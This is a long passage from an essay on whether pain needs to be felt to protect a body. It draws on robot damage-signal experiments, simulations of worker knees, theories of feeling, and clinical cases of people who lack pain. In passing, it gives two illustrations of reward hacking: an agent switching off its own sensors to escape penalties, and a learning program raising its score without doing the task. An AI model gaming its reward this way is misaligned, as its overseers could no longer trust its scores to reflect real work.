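4. With severe pain, it abandons the task and stops resisting, so that anyone can push it, and it needs human help to start again.

Kuehn and Haddadin tried this on a real robot arm, with a commercial fingertip sensor in place of the simulated skin. When a person pressed the sensor with a finger, the arm reacted according to the class of pain. When it touched a plastic cup of freshly boiled water, it turned each joint by five degrees and waited four seconds before going back. The experiment demonstrated withdrawal, the least demanding of the six tasks. The designers had set all the thresholds in advance and the arm learned nothing, so it could touch the same hot cup again.

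In *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals*, Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter (2017) used a damage signal for learning instead. They simulated an arm with a shoulder and an elbow, which had to learn by trial and error to bring its hand within a centimetre of a target. The damage signal rose as either joint approached the limit of its movement. In some versions, the learner received this signal as information about the state of its arm. In others, the program subtracted it from the reward as a punishment. One version used the signal in both ways, and one didn't use it at all.

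Learners that received the signal as information ended up with position errors about 31% smaller than learners that received neither the signal nor the punishment, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Throughout training, punished learners made errors about 44% larger than learners with neither, and they strained their joints about 50% more, even though they were being punished for joint strain.

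Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues suspect that the trouble came from adding reward and punishment together. A reward of 100 with a punishment of 90 gives a total of 10, which the learner can't distinguish from a reward of 10 with no punishment. This is a good general point, but it may not explain their result. The best reward in their search was 10 and the best punishment only 0.1, so adding the punishment would barely have reduced the reward.

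The agent at the hot strip stores the values of food and damage separately until it has to choose, so a wound can double the penalty for damage without changing the value of food. If it stored only the totals, it would have to relearn them after each injury. Seymour likewise reports evidence that people learn the values of pain and relief separately and combine them to guide choice. So an animal may need a common currency only when it chooses, which makes it less obvious that the currency should be a lasting feature of its experience.

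### A simulated knee

More recent work examines how useful a damage signal is. An agent with only one body can't find out how fast that body wears without wearing it out. *Nociception as a Control Primitive* (Maass, preprint, September 2026) simulates the knees of 2,000 floor layers, using published figures for cartilage loss. Some knees wear faster than others, and the workers don't know which kind they have.

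Each worker starts at 16 and can work until 65, dividing every year among eight kinds of working day. The best-paid days involve kneeling, which damages the knee. The damage signal rises with the load on the knee and its existing wear. Maass calls this signal "felt" but adds that "nothing affective is implemented", so the term does not mean that the workers experience it.

Once a year, the worker chooses the mix of work that solves

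$$\text{maximise } \sum_j a_j\,\hat{y}_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j a_j\,\hat{c}_j \le \tau$$

where $a_j$ is the share of time for work of kind $j$, $\hat{y}_j$ is what the worker expects it to yield, $\hat{c}_j$ is the damage signal the worker remembers from it and $\tau$ is a ceiling, set at 0.38. (The agent at the hot strip would accept any amount of damage for enough food. This one won't go above the ceiling whatever the pay.) Work that the agent hasn't tried counts as harmless.

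An invented example shows why memory matters. A worker does one of three jobs each year. Laying floors pays 10 and gives a damage signal of 0.6, laying carpets pays 8 and gives 0.5, and light repairs pay 6 and give 0.2.

- A worker with a lasting memory lays floors in the first year and finds that they exceed the ceiling. It then tries carpets, which are the best-paid work it doesn't know to be harmful, and finds that they exceed it too. In the third year it moves to repairs and stays there.
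- A worker that remembers only the previous year goes from floors to carpets. By then it has forgotten what floors did to its knee, so it goes back to them. It alternates between the two and never reaches repairs.
- A worker that remembers nothing lays floors every year.

The simulated floor layers behaved similarly. Those that kept only the latest signal went back to heavy work 6.6 times in an average working life, while those with a lasting memory never did.

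| What the worker does | Works until age | Career output |
|---|---|---|
| ignores the damage signal | 55.2 | 33.7 |
| uses only the latest signal | 56.2 | 34.3 |
| uses the signal and remembers it | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| spares the knee from the first day | 61.5 | 34.4 |

With the signal and a lasting memory, 69% of the workers had longer careers than they would have had without them, and none had shorter ones. But about 23% produced less over their careers. The workers that spared their knees from the start lasted longest, but they had to know in advance which work was gentlest, and they produced less than the workers that learned this themselves.

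Memory isn't always an advantage. Maass also simulated a robot that lifts patients. The damage signal extended its service life from 51 months to 323, but adding a memory shortened it by 34 months. This robot has, in effect, a small model of how each task loads its motors, so it can predict the strain of a task without doing it. A planner with a good model has less need for a record of past damage.

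The result most directly relevant to feeling comes from a simulated fleet of machines. Each machine had one kind of work that it couldn't tolerate, and only an accident revealed which. A third accident destroyed the machine. Maass used reinforcement learning to train agents to choose the work. With the damage signal and a memory, they lost 15% of their machines. Without the signal they lost 55%, and without the memory 53%. Maass also trained agents with both the signal and the memory but no penalty for damage, so nothing in their instructions marked the signal as bad. They lost 9%, which was not significantly different from 15%. These agents still had a reason to protect the machines, because a destroyed machine does no more work.

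A damage signal could matter to an agent without being unpleasant. In the fleet, an agent whose only goal was its output could treat the signal as plain information and still avoid damage. The food-loving agent at the hot strip is a smaller example of the same thing.

Maass's results come only from simulation, and the benefit depends on the circumstances. In a version where a work rule limited kneeling for everyone, the workers with the signal and memory stopped about a year earlier on average than those without, and 44% of them lost working time. Above all, the floor layers don't plan very far ahead. They compare remembered harms and never predict the state of their knees ten years later. They weigh harm against gain and adjust as their knees wear, but the simulation doesn't test whether they could cope with a danger unlike any they had met.

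### Do these machines feel nothing?

These systems show that engineers can build the functions. They show that the functions don't require feeling only if the systems themselves feel nothing, which people usually take for granted. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues mention in passing the view that robots will probably never experience pain. Maass's remark that nothing affective is implemented describes only what was programmed.

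On some published theories, some of these systems come close to having feelings. Campero (2024), in *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience*, collects 13 conditions that researchers have linked to felt pleasure and pain. The list includes Farnsworth and Elwood's anticipatory behavioural autonomy, Seymour's learning signal, and the idea that pain occurs when nociceptive signals cross a threshold of intensity. Taken literally, the threshold idea implies that Kuehn and Haddadin's robot arm feels pain, which is a good reason to doubt the literal reading. Campero doesn't claim that any one of these conditions is enough for feeling, and notes that the researchers who proposed them differ on whether they are necessary, sufficient or merely important.

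Campero also describes a feature of pain that the agent at the hot strip lacks. People in pain want the experience itself to stop, so they take painkillers even when these do nothing for the injury. The agent would have no use for a painkiller, because its penalties are attached to burns and not to the signals that burns produce. An engineer could attach the penalties to the signals instead, but the agent would then gain by switching off its own sensors, if it could, and would soon be in danger. The sum in the example therefore does not fully imitate human pain, but the missing feature is easy to add, and adding it would hardly convince anyone that the agent had begun to suffer.

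It seems safe to assume that the calculation at the hot strip involves no feeling, since a pocket calculator could do it. The same goes for the floor layers' annual decision, which would fit on a spreadsheet. If so, feeling isn't naturally necessary for adjusting to an injury or weighing harm against gain, at least in settings this simple. The assumption is less safe for planners that are more like animals, with detailed models of the world and of their own bodies. Whether such a planner would be conscious depends on what consciousness is.

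How well planners without feelings cope outside narrow settings is a separate question that only experiments can settle. The hot strip and Maass's workers don't show that a machine without feelings could handle a burning barn. At the hot strip, someone has already listed the options and supplied the odds. Maass's workers choose among eight kinds of day, and a single number represents how much each one hurts their knees. The dog in the barn has to notice for itself that the hayloft is a way out.

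If a robot did fail in the barn, however, its designers would first suspect its vision or its model of fire. To blame the lack of feeling, they would have to explain what feeling does that better sensors, memory and prediction could not. Kolodny, Moyal and Edelman, whose theory is also on Campero's list, suggest that pain is a penalty imposed on competing parts of a mind so that none of them can exaggerate its claims without consequence.

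## What work could the feeling itself do?

The usual answer is that an animal in pain wants it to stop, which motivates the animal to look after itself better than if it merely registered the damage. In *A possible evolutionary function of phenomenal conscious experience of pain*, Kolodny, Moyal and Edelman (2021) argue that this doesn't yet explain what the feeling itself contributes. They imagine a self-driving car with a reward function, a rule for scoring the results of its actions, that puts a high value on avoiding danger. If those scores directly determine what the car does, it will avoid danger without feeling anything. An Open University philosophy course makes a similar point about a robot called Cog, which someone could program to take avoiding action whether or not it had any experiences.

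People often compare pain to a smoke alarm. Kolodny and colleagues agree that it is useful to know about a fire, but argue that an alarm could trigger an evacuation order without anyone feeling afraid. They rule out several other functions for feeling on similar grounds. Reflexes handle withdrawal, and avoiding the same thing later requires only a record that it was harmful. Working out which earlier action caused the harm also requires only information, as the learner in the corridor showed. Even regret, which some researchers think helps people follow the norms of their group, could in principle be a mental note not to do the same thing again.

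### Replacing the feeling

We can test any job proposed for the feeling of pain by imagining the feeling replaced with an unfelt state that has the same causes and effects, and asking whether the benefit disappears. If the job is to make an animal rest a broken leg, an unfelt signal that made it rest for just as long would let the leg heal just as well.

Any benefit to survival is an effect, so an unfelt state with all the same effects would have the same benefit. Every proposal that defines the job of feeling by what it does for survival will therefore fail this test, unless no unfelt state could have those effects. A proposal that fails hasn't explained why the job has to be done by something felt. Feeling may still do the job, just as hearts pump blood even though a mechanical pump could do the same work.

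### Pain as the price of a bid

Kolodny and colleagues look to the biology of signals for a function that the feeling of pain itself could serve. The biologist Amotz Zahavi argued that peahens can trust a peacock's long tail as a sign of quality because it is a burden only a strong male can bear. Chicks in a nest compete for food by calling, and the energy this takes can discourage them from exaggerating their hunger.

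Kolodny and colleagues think signals within a brain need a similar check. Their model adapts the actor-critic design, which is common in learning systems. In this design, some parts select actions and another evaluates the results.

1. Several actors compete to control the body. An actor is a process that promotes one plan for one kind of situation, such as pushing on through a thorn bush.
2. Each actor has an account, which reflects how far its past confidence was justified. This account is separate from the record of rewards.
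3. To take control, an actor has to bid, and the price is the same for all of them. They pay before anyone knows how the plan will turn out.
4. The critic then assesses the result and pays or fines the actor responsible.
5. Actors that are often overconfident run short and lose influence, while reliable ones can afford to bid again.

On this account, pain is the paying of the price, and a worse pain is a higher price. Pleasant feelings top up the accounts.

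Bidding is a metaphor, because an actor is a pattern of brain activity and has no desires. Its bids can still be too high, meaning that it takes control more often than its results justify. To see how a price could prevent this, suppose an actor gains 5 points when its plan succeeds and loses 1 when it fails.

| How often the plan succeeds | Average change per turn if bids are free | Average change if a bid costs 3 |
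|---|---|---|
| 80% | +3.8 | +0.8 |
| 40% | +1.4 | −1.6 |

If bids use no points, both accounts grow, even though one of the plans fails more often than it succeeds. If each bid uses 3 points and both actors start with 10, then after five turns each, the more reliable actor will have 14 points on average and the less reliable one will have 2, which is too few for another bid.

Kolodny and colleagues give the example of someone reaching for blackberries deep in a bramble thicket. The thorns hurt, as thumbtacks and nails have before, but the person pushes on and gets the berries. The critic then evaluates the outcome based on how sweet the berries were, how badly the thorns scratched and how confident the person had been. The result makes the person more or less confident about pushing on next time. Similarly, someone carrying a very hot pot may put up with a burnt palm because dropping the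 pot would be worse.

They suggest that the actors in the brain are loops of nerve fibres. These run from the cortex through the basal ganglia, a group of evolutionarily old structures deep in the brain, then through the thalamus and back to the cortex. The loops help to select actions by enabling one and inhibiting the rest, and they change with learning. Anatomists have distinguished about 50 areas that such loops pass through in the mouse, so there could be many actors. The basal ganglia are also involved in pain.

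This shows that the brain has suitable parts, but not that it uses them in this way. If the model is right, the loops should carry a measure of bidding strength that differs from the reward signals researchers already know about, and pain should reduce it. Building a similar reduction into an artificial actor-critic system should also improve its learning. Kolodny and colleagues leave both predictions for future work. Testing the second could show that the reduction is useful, but not that it has to be felt. They say it is "very much an open question" whether engineers could add this reduction without also creating pain.

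The model fails the replacement test because the points in the example weed out the unreliable actor without being felt. Keeping bids free and raising the fine for failure from 1 point to 4 would also shrink that actor's account. Kolodny and colleagues ask why pain should work better than a direct connection that lets the critic suppress the actor at fault, and answer, "It isn't necessarily." They suggest that early animals may have managed without pain, and that the present arrangement was hard to undo once it had evolved. Similarly, a chick that stopped begging while its siblings carried on would go hungry. This might explain why animals rely on pain, but it doesn't show that pain is necessary.

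To explain why paying the price should feel like anything, they also appeal to Dynamical Emergence Theory, which identifies experience with certain patterns in how a system's state changes over time. If the theory is right, the right kind of payment is itself the pain. But someone could equally claim that the right kind of motivation is the pain, and then the self-driving car would no longer show that motivation leaves nothing for feeling to do. Anyone who rejects such claims can imagine an unfelt payment as easily as an unfelt motive. Either way, it is hard to see why bidding should be a better candidate than motivation.

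### Feelings that become goals

In *The value of consciousness*, Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues (2025) think, much as Cabanac did, that feelings stand in for fitness, which no animal can observe directly. A thirsty animal feels that something is wrong with its present state and that it should drink, without needing to know anything about dehydration. For this to work, the animal also needs systems that use the feeling to learn, compare options and set goals, and these systems must have evolved alongside the feeling.

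Moncoucy and colleagues add that feelings then became goals in their own right. Sweetness once led people to scarce sources of energy. Sugar is now plentiful, but people still pursue the taste, sometimes to the point of illness. People also jump off cliffs with parachutes for the thrill. They compare this to Goodhart's law, the economic principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They argue that the experience can't be a mere by-product, because people seek the experience itself.

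Moncoucy and colleagues also cite evidence that feeling is needed for learning. People with pain asymbolia, who recognise pain but don't mind it, often fail to protect themselves. In a series of experiments by Skora and colleagues, including a registered replication, people did not learn which action went with a hidden cue. Moncoucy and colleagues call this result rather decisive and conjecture that people have to feel rewards before they can make full use of them. But Skora and colleagues hid the cues, not the rewards, so their experiments leave open whether people could learn from a reward they don't feel.

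Moncoucy and colleagues concede that an unconscious system could in principle signal value. Their case rests on feelings being goals, but an unfelt signal can become a goal too. Goodhart's law is about economic statistics, which nobody feels. A learning program that gets points for collecting coins may find a way to raise its score without collecting any, which doesn't suggest that it enjoys the points. Moncoucy and colleagues would answer that the program doesn't care about its score, and that the score matters only because of the responses it triggers. That is probably true, but it leaves open what, if anything, caring makes an animal do.

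They also argue that people who pursue pleasure want a certain experience, not stimulation of their opioid receptors. This describes how people think of their goals. Someone who has never heard of hydrogen can ask for a glass of water and still get H₂O. Similarly, the pleasure someone seeks could be a brain process, even if they don't think of it that way.

If unfelt signals replaced these feelings, the creature would still eat the sugar, but without enjoying it, and nothing would matter to it as things matter to us. That would be a real loss, perhaps the greatest possible, but it wouldn't leave the creature less protected from damage. If anything, the examples of sugar and cliff-jumping show that pursuing feelings for their own sake can lead people into harm.

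In reply, Moncoucy and colleagues say that unfelt versions of these abilities are "a logical rather than a nomological or temporal possibility". A nomological possibility is one that the laws of nature permit. Their reason is that to suppose unfelt versions exist, we must either rely on pure speculation or imagine a different evolutionary history. But the laws of nature permit many histories that never happened, such as one in which birds evolved without feathers. Their reason therefore supports the claim that animals, as they happened to evolve, rely on feeling, but it doesn't show that only feeling could provide these abilities.

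### Where do reasons stop?

Another argument is that a planner without feeling would lack an ultimate reason to act. Suppose the dog in the burning barn could ask itself why it should get out. It should get out to avoid being burned, and it should avoid being burned because burns can kill. It then needs a reason to avoid dying. If every answer appeals to a further goal, the dog never reaches a reason to move, so something has to count as good or bad in itself.

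A fixed response would get the dog moving, but only by bypassing the planner. A report that the dog's skin is at 45 °C gives the planner information but no reason to act on it. An engineer could supply an ultimate reason by giving the planner an overall goal, such as staying alive. Evolution couldn't easily do the same, because it works by modifying animals that already have separate drives, such as hunger and fear, and those animals have to survive in every generation. On this argument, the body must therefore send signals that the planner treats as good or bad without needing a reason. Other considerations can outweigh these signals, but the planner can't reason them away. Someone who knows that the dentist is helping may sit still, but the drill hurts anyway. On the same view, these signals are what we call feelings when they become part of a planner's lasting model of itself.

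A planner does need some values that it accepts without further reasons. The agent at the hot strip already has one, because it subtracts a penalty for burns and can't evaluate whether that penalty is justified. A chess program's goal of winning needs no further reason either. Reasoning can't change a number that the planner can't alter, so the penalty doesn't have to be felt to be immune to argument. The agent also doesn't need a designer to give it one overall goal. Evolution could supply separate penalties for hunger, heat and injury, and the planner could add them up.

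Claims about people give the argument some support. According to Kolodny and colleagues, Carruthers holds that neither goals nor beliefs about what is good can move someone to act without emotion or feeling, but he relies on facts about human brains. Patients with akinetic mutism, which can follow damage to parts of the frontal lobes, are awake but hardly speak or move. Some who recover recall that nothing seemed to matter. This suggests that knowledge and intelligence aren't enough to make a person act. But the damage may have destroyed an unfelt value signal along with any feeling, so these cases can't show which loss kept the patients from acting.

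The step from signals to feelings also depends on two meanings of "matter". A burn matters in one sense to any system that reliably gives up other things to avoid it, and in another sense to someone because it hurts. The regress shows that a planner needs things to matter in the first sense, and the replacement would provide this. Concluding that they must then also matter in the second sense requires a further reason.

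### Changing course within a lifetime

Lacalli (2024), in *The function(s) of consciousness*, considers how fast behaviour can change. A response fixed by evolution takes generations to change. Conditioning is faster, but Lacalli thinks it works only within limits that evolution has also fixed. He proposes that consciousness lets the individual interrupt a preset sequence of actions, using its own memories to decide when.

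He imagines an early mammal looking for food.

1. The animal starts towards the food, perhaps without any conscious decision.
2. It meets an odour that it remembers from an earlier danger, and the memory brings back a feeling of fear.
3. The fear slows or stops the approach. Recalling the danger takes time, so the fear changes an action that has already begun.
4. At the same moment, cells in the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory and navigation, are registering where the animal is. The brain links this place with fear.
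5. When the animal next reaches the place, the fear returns, even if the odour has gone.

Over time the animal builds a map on which each place has a value, and it can use the map to choose safer paths. This is more flexible than the worm's response to a barrier, because the animal has learned the dangers of its own territory.

But a delivery robot could store a danger score for every street and slow down or turn back wherever the score was high. In Maass's simulations, a lasting memory of damage kept workers away from harmful jobs although nothing in the program felt bad. So the benefit in Lacalli's example seems to come from the memory. Lacalli accepts that an unconscious mechanism might be just as effective, and says that "something of a leap of faith" is needed to suppose otherwise. He suggests that conscious feelings might help to label memories or give them more influence when recalled.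 He cites evidence that consciousness plays a role in both, but that evidence is again about how brains like ours work.

Lacalli also considers whether a conscious signal that reached many parts of the brain at once could replace some nerve connections, much as Wi-Fi replaces cables. This would be an advantage because nerve connections take resources to build and maintain. He can't estimate the saving, since nobody knows how neurons would receive such a signal. But hormones already do something similar, whether or not anyone feels their effects.

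Lacalli also argues from evolution. People have many distinct feelings, such as fear, thirst and nausea. A single lucky mutation might have made some brain process conscious, but he thinks this variety could only have built up gradually, as natural selection favoured each feeling because it improved behaviour. He calls the result "species memory". The experience of past generations has shaped the genes that build the circuits for each feeling, so each animal can feel fear much as its ancestors did. The animal's own memory then links the feeling to particular things, such as a large striped shape with sharp teeth.

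This argument does not count against the view that feelings are useless, because selection acts on circuits through their effects rather than on the feelings themselves. Fear and thirst call for different behaviour, so different circuits would evolve for them even if feelings did nothing. If each circuit came with its own feeling, the feelings would vary too. Lacalli also argues that consciousness must have had some advantage over the alternatives, since it did evolve. It may have, but selection could only act on the variations that arose, and an equally effective unfelt mechanism might never have been among them.

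### Could a conscious learner avoid suffering?

Agarwal and Edelman (2020), in *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering*, ask whether, if consciousness helps a system learn, engineers could build a machine that has this advantage but doesn't suffer. The machine would have to suffer if the philosopher Thomas Metzinger is right that suffering is necessary for a system to motivate itself and behave with real intelligence.

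Agarwal and Edelman mention evolutionary simulations in which good feelings alone motivated agents less well than a mixture of good and bad feelings. Because the "feelings" in such simulations are variables in a program, the result suggests that a learner benefits from negative value signals, but not that those signals have to be felt as pain.

Following Metzinger, they take suffering to require an unpleasant state that the sufferer identifies with and cannot escape. They consider four ways of preventing suffering in a machine while keeping it conscious.

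- The machine could have no model of itself. But then, they argue, it couldn't treat its experiences as its own or act as one thing among others in the world.
- It could have no negative experiences. But then it wouldn't prefer reaching its goals to failing.
- It could always be aware that its experiences are only representations, as a lucid dreamer knows that the dream isn't real. Agarwal and Edelman think that attending to all this processing would slow it down for little benefit.
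- It could keep its self-model and its negative experiences but stop identifying with them.

Agarwal and Edelman favour the last of these. They suggest designing and training machines to identify with the bare awareness that some experienced meditators describe as underlying every other experience. The negative signals would still guide behaviour, just as breathing continues without attention. The two also suggest widening the machine's idea of itself to include its critic, so that the machine would understand where its bad feelings came from and see that they could end.

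This is in effect a partial replacement test, which would show whether performance drops when suffering is removed but some experience remains. Agarwal and Edelman expect that it wouldn't, but they offer only an argument, not a working machine, and they leave the question open. If they are right, pain can serve its function without anyone suffering, though the remaining experience might still be necessary.

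Their most radical suggestion is to remove the experience as well, but only during routine tasks. "Sentinel" programs would switch on the machine's conscious self-model when it faced a difficult choice or a threat to its survival. They mention a description of an ageing cat hesitating before an uncertain leap onto a tumble dryer as an example of when consciousness is most intense. This fits the idea that only demanding tasks require feeling. But the sentinels would have to recognise unfamiliar dangers without consciousness. If they could do that reliably, it would be harder to say what consciousness adds.

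### Can the feeling be replaced at all?

Defenders of these proposals can reply that nobody could carry out the replacement, perhaps because the laws of nature rule it out. We can describe an engine that turns all the heat it takes in into motion, but no real engine can run like that, because some heat always escapes. Likewise, any system that performs all of pain's functions might produce the feeling, even though a description of those functions doesn't mention it. Consciousness would then be necessary under the laws of nature, but it might contribute nothing to those functions, just as waste heat doesn't drive the engine. There is also no well-tested law connecting planning and feeling comparable to the one physicists have for heat engines.

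A functionalist can reply instead that the replacement would itself be the feeling. Anything that everybody saves, counts as wealth and accepts as payment is money. If pain is likewise whatever has the right causes and effects, then a state with all of them is pain and can't be unfelt. The replacement would keep the benefit because it would keep the pain. Kolodny and colleagues lean towards a reply of this kind. So do Moncoucy and colleagues when they suggest that a signal becomes felt by feeding into the right systems for learning and control. But they also say that these systems may not be enough for consciousness, and if they aren't, a signal could feed into the same systems and still be unfelt.

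This reply is more convincing for a replacement with all of pain's effects than for one that only protects the body. Besides protecting the body, pain makes people groan, take painkillers, describe it to a doctor and wonder whether it will ever stop. It would be hard to insist that a state with all these effects was unfelt. But a replacement can prevent damage with only the effects that keep the body safe, such as making an animal rest an injury, remember a danger or compare two ways out of a barn. To show that avoiding damage requires feeling, a functionalist has to argue that these effects alone are enough to make a state felt.

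## What happens to people who lack pain or its unpleasantness?

Some people grow up unable to feel pain, and many of them injure themselves badly. These are the cases people cite most often as evidence that pain has to be felt to protect the body.

One of the best-known people who lack pain is a girl called Tanya, a patient of the surgeon Paul Brand. He and Philip Yancey tell her story in *The gift nobody wants* (1993). As a toddler, she bit off the tip of a finger and painted with the blood. Once she could walk, she left nails and tacks in her feet, and because she didn't limp on a twisted ankle, she twisted it again and again. By age 11 she had lost both legs and most of her fingers. Her lack of pain may not explain all of this, though, because she had also learned that her parents gave in to her whenever she threatened to bite a finger.

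Doctors call the condition congenital insensitivity to pain, and not every case is as severe. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes a British girl who bit her fingers while teething, scraped her feet raw learning to walk and bit her tongue until it ulcerated. When she broke a bone in her foot at the age of four, she showed so little pain that doctors mistook the redness for an infection, and weeks passed before anyone X-rayed it. By five, however, she had stopped biting her fingers because adults had taught her and reasoned with her. A woman of 37, described in *Neuropathic pain in a patient with congenital insensitivity to pain*, had burns, minor fractures and injuries to her eyes and tongue as a child, but little other medical history. (After giving birth she developed nerve pain, apparently the first pain she had ever felt.)

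People often say that those with the condition die young. The philosopher David Bain says so in *When Pain Isn't Painful*, and *A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl* lists injuries among the causes of a shorter life expectancy, but neither gives figures. The claim may be true of one form, congenital insensitivity to pain with anhidrosis (CIPA), in which people also can't sweat. *A novel NTRK1 splice site variant causing congenital insensitivity to pain* notes that doctors rarely report CIPA in adults. But children with CIPA also overheat, which can cause seizures, and many have intellectual disabilities. Deaths from overheating are not evidence of the value of pain.

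Nobody knows how common CIPA is. *Silent Suffering* estimates that it affects one in 125 million births, while estimates for Japan are as high as one in 600,000. The first figure is almost certainly too low. With roughly 130 million births a year, it would mean about one affected baby a year worldwide, yet a single hospital followed 35 patients between 1990 and 2013 (Mckenzie, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Congenital Pain-Insensitivity Syndromes in Perioperative Anesthesia and Analgesic Target Identification*). Those patients had 358 procedures under anaesthesia, about ten each, which Mckenzie and colleagues attribute mostly to injuries, fractures and late treatment.

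### The missing signal

These injuries show that people need something their nociceptors normally provide, but that may not be the feeling of pain, because the damage signal is also missing or badly weakened in all the well-established forms of the condition. Mutations in the genes NTRK1 (the cause of CIPA) and PRDM12 stop nociceptors from developing properly or make them die early. Mutations in SCN9A disable a channel that nociceptors need to fire and pass on their signals normally.

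Someone born without working nociceptors lacks not only pain but also the withdrawal reflex, the sensitisation that protects a wound and the signal that teaches people what to avoid. Their injuries therefore don't show that conscious pain is what protects other people. The experiment that blocked nociceptors in injured squid has the same problem.

Some of the injuries suggest that signals people don't feel provide much of the usual protection. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on learning systems, quotes a description of Miss C., who had damage to her knees, hip and spine. Her surgeon attributed it to the lack of the protection that pain usually gives joints. She apparently didn't shift her weight when standing or turn over in her sleep. But most people do both without noticing any pain, the second while asleep. They may feel a slight discomfort and forget it, but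 an unfelt signal from the joint would explain the movements just as well.

The condition can also cause harm that has nothing to do with behaviour. *Silent Suffering* notes that the nerve fibres missing in CIPA normally help to maintain bone, so some fractures may result from weaker bones. *A Boy Who Knows No Pain* adds that wounds heal slowly. The British girl is a better test because she has the SCN9A form and normal intelligence. She gets upset when she sees blood, and she learned to stop biting her fingers even though it never hurt. Adults can also check their bodies for injuries. Sight and advice can therefore partly replace pain, but only for injuries that someone thinks to look for.

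### Pain that does not bother people

We can learn more from people whose brains still receive damage signals but who don't find the result unpleasant. This seems to happen in pain asymbolia, a rare condition that can follow a stroke or a brain tumour. People with asymbolia say that a pinprick causes pain, but that the pain doesn't bother them. (The standard definition makes pain unpleasant, so it would not count this as pain. Bain concludes instead that pain can be neutral.)

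Erwin Stengel and Paul Schilder described the first case of pain asymbolia in 1928. *Pain suffering and the self* quotes their account of a woman who reacted to pricks, pinches and blows "either not at all or insufficiently" and never tried to get away from the investigator. In 1988, Berthier and colleagues described six stroke patients who could feel painful stimuli but did not pull away or get upset. None of the six responded normally to threatening gestures, and five also ignored spoken threats. The patients "seemed incapable of learning appropriate escape or protective behaviors". Bain writes that some people with asymbolia have put their hands in flames or jammed things into their eyes.

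Pain asymbolia appears to support the view that avoiding damage requires felt pain. Patients have working nociceptors and can report what the nociceptors detect, but without the unpleasantness they fail to protect themselves. Moncoucy and colleagues cite asymbolia for this reason.

However, the patients also ignore threats that don't hurt. A truck nearly ran over one of Stengel's patients, who recognised its horn but did not react. Others did not flinch when someone jabbed a needle towards their eyes. If they had lost only the unpleasantness of pain, they should still have avoided dangers they could see or hear, as people born without pain try to do. The philosopher Colin Klein suggests that they no longer care about their own bodies. Bain builds on this idea by arguing that pain is unpleasant because it presents damage as bad for us, which it can do only if we care about our bodies. He admits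 that this doesn't easily explain why some people still have unpleasant pain in a limb that they feel isn't theirs and seem not to care about.

If Klein is right that these patients have stopped caring, the lack of unpleasantness may not be what endangers them. The danger and the lack of unpleasantness could both result from the loss of something more basic, perhaps an unfelt value signal. The agent at the hot strip would behave in much the same way if a fault set its penalty for burns to zero. It would still detect the heat and predict the burn, but walk straight across.

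The reports are also disputed. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts only about 30 cases, though *Pain asymbolia*, a German review, suggests that the condition may be more common than doctors assume. The woman in the 1928 report had sensory aphasia, which makes it hard to understand speech, so her answers may be unreliable. Berthier's team tested the six patients soon after their strokes, and the damage often extended beyond the insula, a folded region of cortex, into neighbouring areas. According to *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, nobody has replicated the finding that damage to the insula causes asymbolia. The patient it describes had lost much of the insula on both sides, as well as other areas linked to emotion, and still responded emotionally to pain.

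People have also reported not minding pain after brain surgery or morphine. Brand met a woman in India whose pain had been treated with a lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the frontal lobes. She told him the pain was still agonising but she didn't mind it. According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, people who take morphine before a pain starts say they feel no pain, while those who take it afterwards often say the pain is as intense as ever but no longer bothers them.

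The philosopher Adam Shriver explains such cases by distinguishing two pathways in the brain. One registers where a pain is, how strong it is and whether it burns or stabs, and the other makes it unpleasant and motivates people to avoid it. He suggests that only the first is active in these patients. But he leaves open whether they no longer dislike the pain, dislike it without wanting to avoid it, or just pay less attention to it.

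People who have had lobotomies still react normally to pinpricks. Bain thinks that the pain is still unpleasant for them and that the operation only stops them from worrying about it. If he is right, these patients can't show how people behave without unpleasantness. Their reactions would fit the view that unpleasantness protects people, but would fit equally well the view that an unfelt signal protects them and that the operation left it intact.

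Unpleasantness can apparently also occur without pain. A stroke left one German patient unable to feel heat or pain normally on one side of his body. When researchers applied enough heat to a spot on the affected arm, he became agitated and reported a "clearly unpleasant" feeling. He couldn't identify the feeling or say exactly where it was, and he denied that it was burning or even slightly painful.

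### Brand's artificial warning system

In 1946, Brand started work at a medical college in southern India, where a colleague asked him to find out why people with leprosy developed deformed hands (Nash 2003, *Paul Wilson Brand*). He concluded that the disease did most of its damage indirectly, by destroying the nerves that carry sensation, so that people burned themselves on hot water or cut themselves on splintered tool handles without noticing.

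Brand later received a large grant to develop an artificial pain system. According to Christianity Today, he recruited three professors of electronic engineering, a bioengineer and several biochemists. The team began with a pressure sensor that fitted over the fingertip like a glove and converted pressure into an electric current. The full system used gloves and socks that measured heat and pressure to warn people before they hurt themselves.

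Brand and Yancey write that the team first tried warning patients with flashing lights and with sounds played through a hearing aid. The patients noticed these warnings but often ignored them. For example, someone tightening a screw wanted to finish the job, and stopping was an immediate nuisance, while any injury would come later.

The team then replaced the warnings with electric shocks to a part of the body that could still feel, such as the armpit. The shocks were harder to ignore, but when patients expected a task to set one off, they switched the system off, did the task and switched it on again. The equipment was also complicated and expensive, and after years of work the team abandoned the project.

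Like Brand's group, Ananthan, Srinivasan and colleagues tried shocks. Their 1976 paper, *A Pressure Warning System for Patients With Insensitive Feet to Avoid Ulceration*, describes a device that added up the pressure on the sole for as long as the foot was on the ground. If the total exceeded a preset value, the device gave the wearer short electrical impulses. Adding up the pressure took account of its duration, since moderate pressure can do harm if it lasts long enough.

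### Did the warning have to hurt?

These cases seem to suggest that a warning has to hurt to be effective. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* defends a version of this view. It describes an imaginary creature that feels only pleasure as it carries out its plans, even when running across burning sand to reach water. If there is no water, nothing stops the creature from running until it cripples itself. Pain would force it to reconsider, because pain persists even when a plan outweighs it. The essay adds that a mind able to plan perfectly might not need pain.

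But the essay also identifies the painfulness of pain with its motivating force, the way it unavoidably enters every plan as a penalty. It says that this is not a logical necessity. A penalty can enter every plan without anyone feeling it, as the one for burns does at the hot strip. The argument therefore supports the weaker conclusion that a damage signal has to control action in a way that the planner can't ignore or switch off.

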